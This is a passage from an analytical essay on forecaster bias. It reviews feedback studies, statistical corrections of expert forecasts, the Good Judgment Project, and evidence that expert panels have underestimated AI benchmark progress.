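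Three months is too short to show whether the new habits lasted. Another company bought the firm in 2008 and many of the managers left, so Legerstee and Franses could not track them for longer. The first few forecasts after feedback may also not be typical, since the people in Petersen's simulated economy reacted more strongly to their errors as they gained experience.

The managers also received everything at once, so it is impossible to tell whether they responded to the record of their errors, the description of their habits or the explanation of the model. In laboratory experiments, information about the task has usually helped more than information about past performance, so the explanation of the model may have produced most of the improvement. A company planning its own session would want to know which part helped, because sending each manager a monthly chart of errors is much cheaper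 than flying them all to headquarters.

The results don't show that the managers became less biased, either. A manager's bias is the model's bias plus the average adjustment. The average adjustment fell from +212 units to +44, but Legerstee and Franses do not report whether the model's forecasts were too high or too low on average. If the model was unbiased, the managers' bias fell by about four-fifths. If it was 150 units too low, their bias went from 62 units too high to 106 too low, and larger upward adjustments would have been better.

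Legerstee and Franses knew of only one other study of feedback outside laboratory experiments and surveys. Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2011) examined an online forecasting competition in which entrants submitted forecasts, saw a score based on a random part of them, and could then resubmit. The feedback made their forecasts significantly more accurate. But the entrants were revising forecasts for the same periods, while a sales manager has to use feedback on her May forecast to improve her forecast for June.

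### Which adjustments help in companies?

Forecasters at other companies also tend to forecast too high. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies whose planners adjust a computer's forecasts. In three of the four, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help more than small ones, which often reduced accuracy. Lowering a forecast improved it much more often than raising it did, and planners were more likely to move a forecast in the wrong direction when they raised it.

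An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives more detail by separating three manufacturers, which forecast monthly, from a retailer that forecasts weekly. The table shows the median percentage error of the forecasts that planners chose to change, before and after the change.

| | Median error: before | Median error: after | Median miss: before | Median miss: after | Moved in the wrong direction |
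|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | −9.8% | +9.4% | 20.2% | 17.6% | 34.4% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | +14.0% | −2.2% | 20.7% | 15.7% | 28.3% |
| Retailer, raised | 0.0% | +39.2% | 21.2% | 43.2% | 50.6% |
| Retailer, lowered | +22.3% | −3.6% | 25.0% | 20.9% | 20.5% |

(The paper defines error as forecast minus outcome, but the signs in its own table are the other way round. The figures here follow the definition.)

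The manufacturers' planners were good at spotting which forecasts were too low, but they typically raised them by about 20% when about 11% would have been enough. Raising forecasts reduced the median error but increased the average error from 29.1% to 39.6%, because a few huge increases produced very large errors.

When planners lowered a forecast, they were more likely to lower it too little than too much. This mistake is fairly harmless, because a change in the right direction that is too small still improves the forecast.

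The evidence is mixed on the usual advice to avoid small adjustments. At the manufacturers, the smaller half of upward adjustments went in the right direction only 55% of the time, compared with 74% for the larger half. But Fildes and colleagues found that skipping the smaller half of the planners' adjustments would not generally have improved accuracy. For forecasts that planners had lowered, it would have raised the average miss from 29.8% to 36.0%. Small adjustments are wrong more often but do less damage when they are, and many of the small reductions were useful.

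*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) describes a later case study of a British pharmaceutical company, by Fildes and Goodwin, that found a similar difference between raising and lowering forecasts. Large reductions helped, while increases, especially small ones, made forecasts less accurate on average. The paper also describes a series of studies by Mathews and Diamantopoulos of a British healthcare company whose managers were good at choosing which forecasts to revise. The managers' revisions improved accuracy overall but made the forecasts too optimistic. In Niu's first inflation experiment, by contrast, feedback reduced bias and left accuracy about the same.

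Planners can make biased forecasts without holding mistaken beliefs about sales. The retailer's staff often confused how much they expected to sell with how much they wanted in stock, which probably explains much of the +39.2% error in the table. The pharmaceutical company in the same study preferred to forecast too high. Showing such planners a chart of their errors might not help much, because they may already know that their figures are high. To measure the bias in their sales forecasts, they would need to record those forecasts separately from their stock decisions.

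These planners also had little chance to learn from experience. They saw outcomes every week or month, but their software did not show past errors clearly, and its summary measures were unreliable. Three of the four systems let planners record why they had changed a forecast, but the planners used this feature so haphazardly that they couldn't explain old adjustments from their notes. None of the companies reviewed why adjustments had gone in the wrong direction. The planners' record therefore shows how professionals forecast after years of seeing outcomes but getting very little feedback on their performance.

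### Why weather forecasters learn more easily

Weather forecasters are the standard example of well-calibrated professionals, and researchers have long used them to study probability forecasts outside the laboratory. *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) reported three such experiments. *Impacts of feedback and experience on the quality of subjective probability forecasts* (Murphy and Daan, 1984) compared the first and second years of an experiment at Zierikzee in the Netherlands.

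Murphy and Daan found that calibration feedback was effective. Their evidence is important because it comes from working forecasters and covers two years, while most laboratory studies last a few hours or weeks. But the forecasters also had an extra year of experience by the second year, so we can't tell from comparing the two years how much they would have improved without the feedback.

The task itself makes feedback unusually useful. A forecaster who gives a probability of rain every day for two years makes 730 forecasts. If she says 30% on 100 of those days and it rains on 45 of them, the gap is too large to attribute to chance, even allowing for the tendency of wet days to come in runs. She can correct for it and will know within months whether the change is working.

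A forecaster who makes one prediction a month would need more than eight years to collect 100 outcomes. By then the market might have changed so much that her early errors no longer resembled her recent ones. Weather forecasters also rarely have to argue about what happened, and their forecasts don't affect the weather.

### An hour of training in a forecasting tournament

The best randomised evidence comes from a tournament that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams recruited people to estimate the probability of political and economic events, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned its volunteers to different conditions.

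*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years of the tournament. At the start of the first year, some volunteers received no training and others took one of two courses, each about 45 minutes long. The scenario course taught people to imagine more possible futures and to use decision trees. The probability course taught them to ask how often similar events had happened, to average estimates from several sources, and to watch for errors such as overconfidence.

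The table gives average Brier scores for people who worked alone, on questions that stayed open for at least a month. The tournament added up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so its scores for yes-or-no questions are twice what the method in the earlier examples would give. A forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.50.

| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
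| Year 1: no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1: scenario course | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Year 1: probability course | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Year 2: no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2: probability course | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

The probability course lowered these scores by 6% to 10%. The gain was modest, but it came from less than an hour of teaching and lasted for the whole tournament year, about nine months. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, notes that trained forecasters were more accurate in all four years of the tournament.

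The second year was only a partly independent test, because volunteers stayed in their condition if it continued. Some of that year's untrained group had also taken the scenario course the year before, which would make the benefit of the probability course look smaller than it was.

Training may have worked partly by making people try harder, but extra effort is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Kokotajlo points out that trained forecasters made more predictions per question. Training still had a significant effect when Mellers and colleagues controlled for how often people updated their forecasts and how early they started. However, people can also try harder in ways that these measures don't capture.

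It is less clear which part of the training helped. In later years, trained forecasters labelled their explanations with the principles they had used. Only one principle, comparing the event with similar past events, was significantly linked with accuracy. A forecaster who does this is making her own simple statistical forecast. If 3 of the last 20 comparable leaders left office within a year, she can start from 15% and adjust for how this leader differs. But people chose which principles to use, so those who made such comparisons may have been better forecasters anyway.

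Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, also attribute the project's success to selecting talented forecasters, putting people in teams, grouping the best performers together, and combining forecasts with a formula. The formula gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, then corrected the combined probability for being too cautious or too bold. Its forecasts were up to 60% more accurate than a simple average of forecasts from a control group. The project's lead over its rivals is therefore a poor guide to how much training can help one person.

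### Three years of confidence and accuracy

Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 of the project's volunteers made over three years. On average, the volunteers were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely and were right 63.3% of the time. The table shows how this varied with training and teamwork.

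| | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training cut overconfidence by about half among people who worked alone. The reduction among people in teams was similar in size but not statistically significant. The effect did not noticeably fade during the year, unlike many effects of short training sessions.

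Less overconfidence can explain only a small part of the gain in accuracy. Being 4.3 points too confident at every level adds less than 0.004 to a forecaster's score on the tournament's scale, but the probability course lowered scores by 0.02 to 0.04. Unless the gaps at particular confidence levels were much larger than the average, trained forecasters must also have become better at telling which events would happen. Mellers and colleagues report that training did improve this skill, known as discrimination. The calibration charts in Stone and Opel's experiment did not improve it, perhaps because they contained no advice about how to work out an answer.

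The volunteers were least reliable when they were surest. They claimed absolute certainty in 7.8% of their forecasts and were right in 84% of those. When they said 95%, they were right 90% of the time. Their most extreme forecasts did worst when made soon after a question opened. A rule against saying 100% early would have prevented some of these errors.

Moore and colleagues suspect that regular feedback helped keep the volunteers well calibrated. The project updated volunteers' Brier scores each time a question closed. Since everyone could see their own score, we can't tell from the experiment what difference this feedback made. The volunteers were well calibrated from the start, and those with three years' experience were no better calibrated than those with one. If people were learning from their scores to set their confidence more accurately, we would expect the more experienced volunteers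 to be better calibrated.

A Brier score is also a poor way to teach calibration, because it combines a forecaster's calibration, her discrimination and the difficulty of the questions in one number. A forecaster whose score worsens from 0.30 to 0.36 can't tell whether she was too confident, not confident enough or just unlucky. The tournament therefore doesn't show that calibration charts would have been useless. The training also included a little calibration feedback. Trainees took a short quiz, said how sure they were of each answer, and then learned how accurate they had been.

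These volunteers were well-educated people who followed the news, and the project did not choose them for their expertise on the questions. Those who rated their own knowledge of a question more highly were not noticeably more accurate or better calibrated. The volunteers also had less reason than a public expert to make bold claims, because the project paid them the same regardless of accuracy and rewarded good forecasts only with a place on a leaderboard.

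Recognised experts have a worse record. Moore and colleagues report that the political experts in Philip Tetlock's earlier long-running study were 12 percentage points overconfident on average. They were more than 20 points overconfident about long-term outcomes in their own field, but only about 3 points overconfident about short-term outcomes outside it. Those experts also differed from the tournament forecasters in having no training in using probabilities and little timely feedback. The tournament questions were short-term, open for 114 days on average. Kokotajlo warns that political events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead but much harder to predict five, ten or twenty years ahead.

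### Giving tournament forecasters a machine's prediction

The Good Judgment Project advised people to look for useful models but mostly left them to find their own. In 2017, IARPA began the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which asked research teams to combine human forecasters with machine models. USC Viterbi's *It's Not Magic, It's Science* (2020) describes one entry, SAGE, which gave people information from several machine-learning methods and asked them to use it to make predictions.

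*Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reports results for 1,085 users and 398 questions over eight months. Users could consult a model's prediction before giving their own. The system then combined human and machine forecasts, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to skilled forecasters, and corrected for overconfidence. Its forecasts were more accurate than those of a comparison system that had human forecasters but no machine predictions.

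This agrees with the laboratory finding that a model's forecast usually reduces people's errors, and extends it to real events with uncertain outcomes. But the comparison between the two systems doesn't separate two possible benefits. People may have made better forecasts because they saw the model's prediction, or the final figure may have improved because the system averaged the model's prediction into it. Suppose people see a model's forecast of 40% and forecast 80%, as they would have done without it. A system that weights the two equally gives 60%. If the event doesn't happen, the system's forecast is much better than the people's, even though seeing the model's forecast didn't change theirs.

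Which explanation is right matters a great deal to anyone who wants to make experts themselves less biased, but it may not matter to an organisation that only needs a good final number. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* emphasises the practical advantage that hybrid systems could cover more questions with fewer people at a competitive level of accuracy.

SAGE's users worked before today's large language models became widely available. These models can read news and company documents that an ordinary statistical forecast leaves out. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) proposes using one in place of a human planner to revise a statistical forecast. The model may make only certain kinds of change and has to support each one with evidence. This is partly a response to Fildes and colleagues' finding that company planners' adjustments were often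 biased and their reasons went unrecorded.

A language model might make a planner a better forecaster by advising her, but not by replacing her. She would still have to decide how much weight to give its advice, as she would with any other model's forecast. A fair trial would therefore compare her forecasts with the assistant's own and with those of people who work unaided. If planners miss by 20 units alone and by 15 with an assistant, the assistant seems to be a success, but if its unaltered forecasts miss by only 12, the planners are still making those forecasts worse.

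## Is it better to correct the forecast than the forecaster?

An organisation that knows how an expert tends to err can correct her forecasts with a formula fitted to her past errors, without trying to change how she forecasts. This automatic correction has improved accuracy in most field studies, provided the expert had a long record and a fairly stable bias. Averaging her forecast with a statistical model's has often worked even better. One experiment in which people given feedback outperformed the formula is weak evidence against automatic correction, because its formula was so crude that in one of two trials it made people's answers less accurate.

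### Fitting a line to past forecasts

The simplest correction subtracts the expert's average error, as in Ada's case. Blanc (2016), in *Bias–Variance Aware Integration of Judgmental Forecasts and Statistical Models*, describes a more flexible method that Henri Theil introduced in 1966. The analyst plots past outcomes against the forecasts of them, fits a straight line by regression, and uses the line to convert each new forecast. Suppose the line is

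outcome = 20 + 0.7 × forecast

A forecast of 100 then becomes 90, and a forecast of 40 becomes 48. The expert's high forecasts are too high and her low ones are too low, so the formula moves both towards the middle.

Her average error could easily hide this problem. If half her forecasts are 100 and half are 40, her errors average +10 on the first half and −8 on the second, for a bias of only +1. Theil's method finds the problem by splitting the mean squared error into three parts:

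mean squared error = bias² + (s − r × t)² + (1 − r²) × t²

Here s and t are the standard deviations of the forecasts and the outcomes, and r is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. The second part, called regression bias, measures how far the forecasts exaggerate or understate the differences between outcomes. The third part is random error, which no straight-line correction can remove.

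In the example, s is 30. If outcomes scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 10, the three parts are 1, 81 and 100, which add up to 182. Subtracting the average error would lower the total only to 181, while applying the line would lower it to 100.

These figures assume that the analyst knows the true line. Estimating it from n past forecasts adds roughly 200/n to the squared error in this example, or about 13 with 15 forecasts. The correction still helps here because it removes 82, but if an expert's correctable error were only 10, the correction would make her forecasts worse on average until she had made more than about 20.

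### Rescaling probabilities

A straight line doesn't suit probabilities, because it can produce figures below 0% or above 100%. Analysts can avoid this by working with the odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. They take the logarithm of the odds and fit

corrected log-odds = a + b × stated log-odds

to the events that did and didn't happen. If a is 0 and b is 0.6, a forecast of 90% becomes 79%, 99% becomes 94%, and 10% becomes 21%. A forecast of 50% stays the same. A slope below 1 corrects overconfidence, and a slope above 1 corrects excessive caution. The intercept a corrects a tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low across the board. With an intercept of −0.5 and the same slope, 50% becomes 38% and 90% becomes 69%.

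The formula can't soften a forecast of 100%, because a probability of 100% has infinite odds, so the analyst first has to replace it with something like 99%. The formula also leaves an expert's forecasts in the same order, so, like a calibration chart, it can't help the expert tell which events are more likely.

A group's average probability may need the opposite correction, away from 50%, even if every member is well calibrated. Suppose three forecasters start from even odds, and each then finds a different, independent piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who knew all three pieces of evidence should say 93%. Multiplying the log-odds of 70% by a slope of 3 gives that figure. If all three had read the same evidence, 70% would need no correction.

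*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives this as one reason for the adjustment. The other is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. When the right answer is 95%, a forecaster can err much further down than up, so random errors pull the average towards 50%. Taking the median avoids this second problem but not the first. The right slope for a group therefore depends on both how much information its members share and how overconfident they are, and the analyst should estimate it from the group's own past forecasts.

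### Automatic correction in companies

In *Improving Forecast Accuracy by Guided Manual Overwrite in Forecast Debiasing*, Blanc and Setzer (2015) applied Theil's method to cash-flow forecasts from 34 subsidiaries of a multinational company. Local experts forecast the value of invoices month by month. For each series, the researchers fitted a line to the forecasts and outcomes available at the time, then tested it on later forecasts for 2012 and 2013.

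The correction produced no significant gain when every past month counted equally, but the median improvement in percentage error was 8.0% when recent months counted more. Each month's weight was about 9% lower than that of the month after it, so the weight halved about every seven months. For invoices received by the industrial materials division, the correction increased error by 12.9% with equal weights but reduced it by 10.3% with more weight on recent months, presumably because old errors were a poor guide to new ones.

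The 8.0% may make the method look slightly better than it is. Blanc and Setzer chose that rate of decline because it had worked best in *Analytical debiasing of corporate cash flow forecasts* (2015), their other study of 34 units of a multinational. If the two studies share data, Blanc and Setzer partly tuned the method to the forecasts they tested it on.

Correction helped on average, but the largest corrections produced both the greatest improvements and the greatest new errors. Over a quarter of the forecasts with the largest corrections were already very accurate, missing by less than 20%. An expert may give an unusual forecast because she knows that a customer will pay late, but the formula corrects it as if she were exaggerating.

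Blanc and Setzer suggest asking the expert before making such a correction. If her forecast is far outside the range implied by her past errors, and the sum is large, the software would prompt her to revise or justify it. She could then keep the forecasts she has good reason to make. The proposal is sensible, but the experiments on statistical forecasts suggest that many experts would defend poor forecasts too.

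Other field studies mostly favour correction. In one study in Blanc's review, correction significantly reduced squared error across 6,302 forecasts of company earnings. In another, it cut squared error by nearly 25% across 33 quarterly forecasts by a single economist. *Forecast value added in demand planning*, which pools about 147,000 forecasts from six studies, also reports that a debiasing procedure improved forecasts that planners had adjusted.

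Correction failed most clearly on the average forecasts of a panel of 50 to 60 economists, which it made worse for all four economic measures. Averaging had probably already removed much of the individual bias, leaving little to correct, and all four measures had strong trends.

Trends hide regression bias. If sales double over five years, forecasts and outcomes both rise, and a line fitted to them will have a slope near 1 even if the expert exaggerates every monthly movement. One solution is to fit the line to predicted and actual changes in sales instead of sales levels.

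### Correct or combine?

Correcting an expert's forecast requires a record of the expert's past errors, but taking a plain average of that forecast and a statistical one, as Harvey recommends, does not. *Integrating management judgment and statistical methods to improve short-term forecasts* (Goodwin, 2002) reviews such mechanical methods alongside voluntary ones, in which the forecaster decides how to use the statistics.

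Goodwin tested Theil's correction in *Statistical correction of judgmental point forecasts and decisions* (1996) and *Correct or combine?* (2000). Blanc reports that it made students' forecasts more accurate in the laboratory. In sales data from three companies, it improved accuracy at two, but the gain was statistically significant at only one. Goodwin still estimated that corrected forecasts would have cut the cost of producing too much or too little by 26% to 54%, depending on which mistake was more expensive.

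Blanc compared correction and combination directly on a larger set of cash-flow forecasts, covering 175 series from 41 subsidiaries. The table shows the median change in squared error relative to the experts' own forecasts, so negative figures are improvements. The "best correction" column gives the best of four versions, three of which first removed trends or seasonal patterns. The last two columns show the results of averaging the expert's forecast with one from a statistical model. ARIMA is a flexible family of models that can follow seasonal patterns, while the damped-trend model extends recent growth at a declining rate.

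| Type of series | Plain correction | Best correction | Average with ARIMA | Average with damped trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | −24% | −24% | −15% | −22% |
| Trend | +1% | −8% | −11% | −16% |
| Seasonal | +3% | +3% | −16% | +85% |
| Trend and seasonal | 0% | −20% | −30% | −19% |

Correction did best on stable series, but averaging with a suitable model did better on the other three types. Averaging with ARIMA helped on all four. But the choice of model matters a lot, because the damped-trend model ignores the seasons and nearly doubled the error on seasonal series. The best version in each row is also easier to identify afterwards than in advance.

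The two methods are more alike than they look. On stable series, the fitted slopes were so low that the corrected forecast was in effect mostly a simple statistical forecast, the average of past cash flows, with a small contribution from the expert.

An organisation can also combine forecasts first and correct the result afterwards. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) proposes correcting each combined forecast for a fraction of the previous error, and reports gains that are often larger than those from combining. This works when errors persist from one period to the next. If there is no average bias, subtracting 60% of the last error lowers the mean squared error by 36% when successive errors have a correlation of 0.6, but raises it by 36% when they are uncorrelated.

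### Did people with feedback beat the formula?

Balla and Setzer compared automatic correction with the personal feedback described earlier. For each person who had received no feedback, they calculated the mean percentage error over the first 15 answers and corrected the next 15 by dividing each by 1 plus that error.

| Share of people whose average miss fell | First experiment | Second experiment |
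|---|---|---|
| No feedback, answers left alone | 52.2% | 44.8% |
| No feedback, answers corrected | 26.1% | 48.3% |
| No feedback, answers corrected by category | 50.0% | Not reported |
| Feedback | 64.7% | 75.0% |

Balla and Setzer conclude that people made better use of the feedback than the formula did. But the first two rows concern the same people and answers, and in the first experiment the formula halved the number who improved, from 24 of 46 to 12. The formula was therefore a poor correction, and doing better than it doesn't show that people can do better than a good one.

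The formula can raise the average miss even when it removes the bias completely. Suppose four of a person's answers are 60% too low and the fifth is 90% too high. Her mean error is −30%, so the formula divides everything by 0.7. The four low answers are now 43% too low, and the high one is 171% too high. Her mean error is now zero, but her average miss has risen from 66% to 69%.

It also treated the average of 15 answers as exact. If a person's percentage errors have a standard deviation of 60 points, that average has a standard error of about 15 points, so someone with no bias could easily receive a correction of 15%. It applied a single correction to populations, rivers and mountains, although someone who overestimates populations may underestimate rivers. Fitting each category separately nearly doubled the success rate to 50.0%, even though each correction then rested on only about five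 answers. The remaining gap between this version and feedback could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.15).

Comparing different groups is less of a problem, since Balla and Setzer assigned people to them at random. But these figures, too, show only how many people improved, not by how much. A fairer test would use a longer record and a regression that makes smaller corrections when the evidence is weak.

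### Replacing the expert with a model of her judgments

Judgmental bootstrapping, which Fischer and Harvey used, removes people's inconsistency but not their bias, because its formula ignores the outcomes. Suppose a manager forecasts 1.2 times last month's sales, give or take 10 units depending on her mood. The formula keeps the 1.2 multiplier and removes the variation due to mood. If the right multiplier is 1.0, its forecasts are consistently 20% too high. Bootstrapping can therefore help someone like Ben, if his noise comes from inconsistency, but not Ada.

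Blanc reports that early studies strongly favoured bootstrapping. Later researchers attributed this to unrealistic tasks in which the experts knew nothing beyond the data the formula used. In more realistic tasks, the formula did no better than the expert, who could consider a strike or a new contract.

O'Connor and colleagues found that task feedback worked better than bootstrapping, even when one-off events required an adjustment. But they tested the bootstrapping formula's forecasts as advice, while Fischer and Harvey used their formula to replace the person's final judgment. A person learns little from advice that only repeats her own habits, and she can reintroduce her inconsistency when she decides how far to follow it.

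### Giving better experts more weight

Roger Cooke's "classical model" leaves each expert's forecast unchanged but adjusts its weight. Experts answer the questions of interest and a set of test questions, often about ten, from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert usually gives three values, which she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

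These values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would depart from these shares at least as much as this expert did. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and an expert with a very low calibration score may get no weight.

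Suppose that of ten true answers, 1, 4, 4 and 1 fall into one expert's four intervals, and 3, 2, 2 and 3 into another's. The first expert's calibration score is about 0.83. The second expert's 90% ranges missed six of the ten answers, and her score is about 0.002. Even if her information score were three times the first expert's, she would get less than 1% of the total weight.

Such large differences in weight could reflect luck on a few questions, so the method needs testing on questions that didn't set the weights. In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) did this for 33 studies, repeatedly setting the weights with 80% of the test questions and scoring the combined forecasts on the rest. On a measure that multiplies calibration by information, Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies.

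That is a good record, but the advantage came from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, the weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as equally weighted ones but somewhat less well calibrated. Someone who mainly needs ranges that contain the truth as often as claimed might prefer equal weights. The held-out questions were also test questions, so the result carries over to the questions of interest only if the same experts do well on both. Positive weights also can't remove a bias that all the experts share.

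### When the bias changes

All the methods that learn from an expert's errors need enough comparable forecasts with known outcomes. Blanc calculates that 10 to 20 are usually enough for Theil's method if the bias is substantial and both forecasts and outcomes are normally distributed. Less regular data can require many more. Experts rarely have such a record for distant events, and few long-range forecasts about AI have resolved.

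The correction also depends on the bias lasting. Ada's forecasts were 9 units too high on average. If her bias falls to +6, subtracting 9 leaves it at −3, which is still an improvement, but if it falls to +4, subtracting 9 leaves −5, which is worse than no correction. A correction for average error stops helping once the bias has fallen by more than half. This might happen because Ada improves with experience or because a colleague with different habits takes over her job. Blanc tried to detect such changes statistically and refit the line after each one, but this generally made the corrected forecasts worse, probably because the method mistook random variation for real change.

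Feedback can cause this kind of change. If Ada sees her errors and lowers her forecasts by 9, but the company keeps subtracting 9, the final figures will be 9 too low. An organisation that uses both methods should refit the formula to forecasts made after the feedback.

Experts who know about the correction may also change their forecasts to offset it. Someone who believes sales will be 100, and knows that the company uses the line from the first example, can enter 114 so that the corrected forecast is 100. The formula then removes none of her bias, and when the analyst refits it, she has a reason to exaggerate further. Zellner and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters who compete to be the most accurate have an incentive to misreport their opinions, but research on contests doesn't show how often experts would try to offset a correction. The company could reduce the temptation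 by judging her on the accuracy of the figure she enters, since entering 114 would then make her own record worse.

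## Are expert forecasts of AI progress biased, and in which direction?

To correct a forecast for bias, we need to know which way it tends to miss. Forecasts of AI test scores can be checked within a few years. Broad panels of experts have mostly guessed these scores too low, while people who expected very fast progress have sometimes guessed too high. Forecasts of human-level AI have not come due, so their errors are unknown.

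An expert who underestimates AI progress will forecast scores that are too low and dates that are too late, so her errors will be negative for scores but positive for dates.

### Panels that guessed too low

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of over 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 "superforecasters", who made highly accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

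In late 2025, the panel forecast the best score any AI model would achieve on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33% by the time the institute published the results. The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

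The problems change over time, so later models may score lower on newer sets, although the best score for 2026 will still count as at least 33%. One reader also pointed out that there were only 15 problems. When the panel made its forecasts, the top four models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. Luck could explain some of the gap, because a model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about 5% of the time, and the forecast was for the best result from many models.

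A model's 80% time horizon is the length of software task it can complete with 80% success, measured by the time a human expert needs. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest horizon any AI model would have by the end of the year. The best model's horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

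On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR, which measures these horizons, published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's forecast for December and only 18 minutes below the experts' forecast, with seven months remaining.

Both results come from judging forecasts before their deadlines, which tends to exaggerate how much experts underestimate progress. A record score in May can show that a forecast for December was too low, but we have to wait until December to show that a forecast was too high. Questions whose deadlines have passed therefore give fairer evidence.

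In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 participants forecast AI progress and various threats to humanity. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covers 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. But both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters especially, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Language models scored significantly higher than the forecasters expected on tests of mathematics, academic knowledge and reading comprehension.

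These forecasters may have underestimated test scores without underestimating everything about AI. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed an earlier set of questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power and the number of relevant publications, so raising all their forecasts by the same percentage would have made some of them worse.

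### How early grading can mislead

The longest record comes from surveys of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. In 2016, 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high school history essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the median predictions about seven years later and found that six were too early and six were too late. He judged the prediction for the history essay, 2023, exactly right.

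A simpler check is to count only the milestones that the researchers' median dates put in 2023 or earlier. There were 11, and AI had reached five of them. If each had an even chance of arriving by its median date, we would expect five or six. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, graded the survey separately and gave the researchers a Brier score of 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

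Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022. Alexander graded the new survey in 2023 and counted nine milestones reached earlier than predicted and none later. No prediction could yet have been late, because the earliest median date was 2024, so the count doesn't establish a reversal from the previous survey.

The size of the errors is more informative. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey ended, and Alexander's judges ruled that it had reached five new milestones. The researchers had expected these milestones to take between four and ten years. They also predicted future dates for at least three things that AI had already done, including beating champion poker players, which they expected in 2027.

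The 2022 researchers clearly misjudged what AI could do at the time. But a single system reached all five of the new milestones, so they are closer to one large surprise than five separate ones. The researchers also predicted the order of events poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between how soon they expected a milestone and whether AI reached it. Moving every date earlier by the same number of years would not have changed that correlation.

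### Forecasters who expected fast progress

In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people took a survey about AI in the coming year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with the survey's organisers in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Many participants were early in their AI careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they expected much faster AI progress than the institute's panel did.

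| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points |
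| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | −$14.4bn |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | +1.4 points |

(OpenAI's o3 model raised some of the starting scores soon after the survey opened, including FrontierMath from 2% to 24%.)

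The four benchmark errors average −6.6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6. These forecasters may have leaned slightly low, but four results are too few to establish that. They underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the starting figure was out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4bn. Even a forecaster who started from that figure and expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19.2bn.

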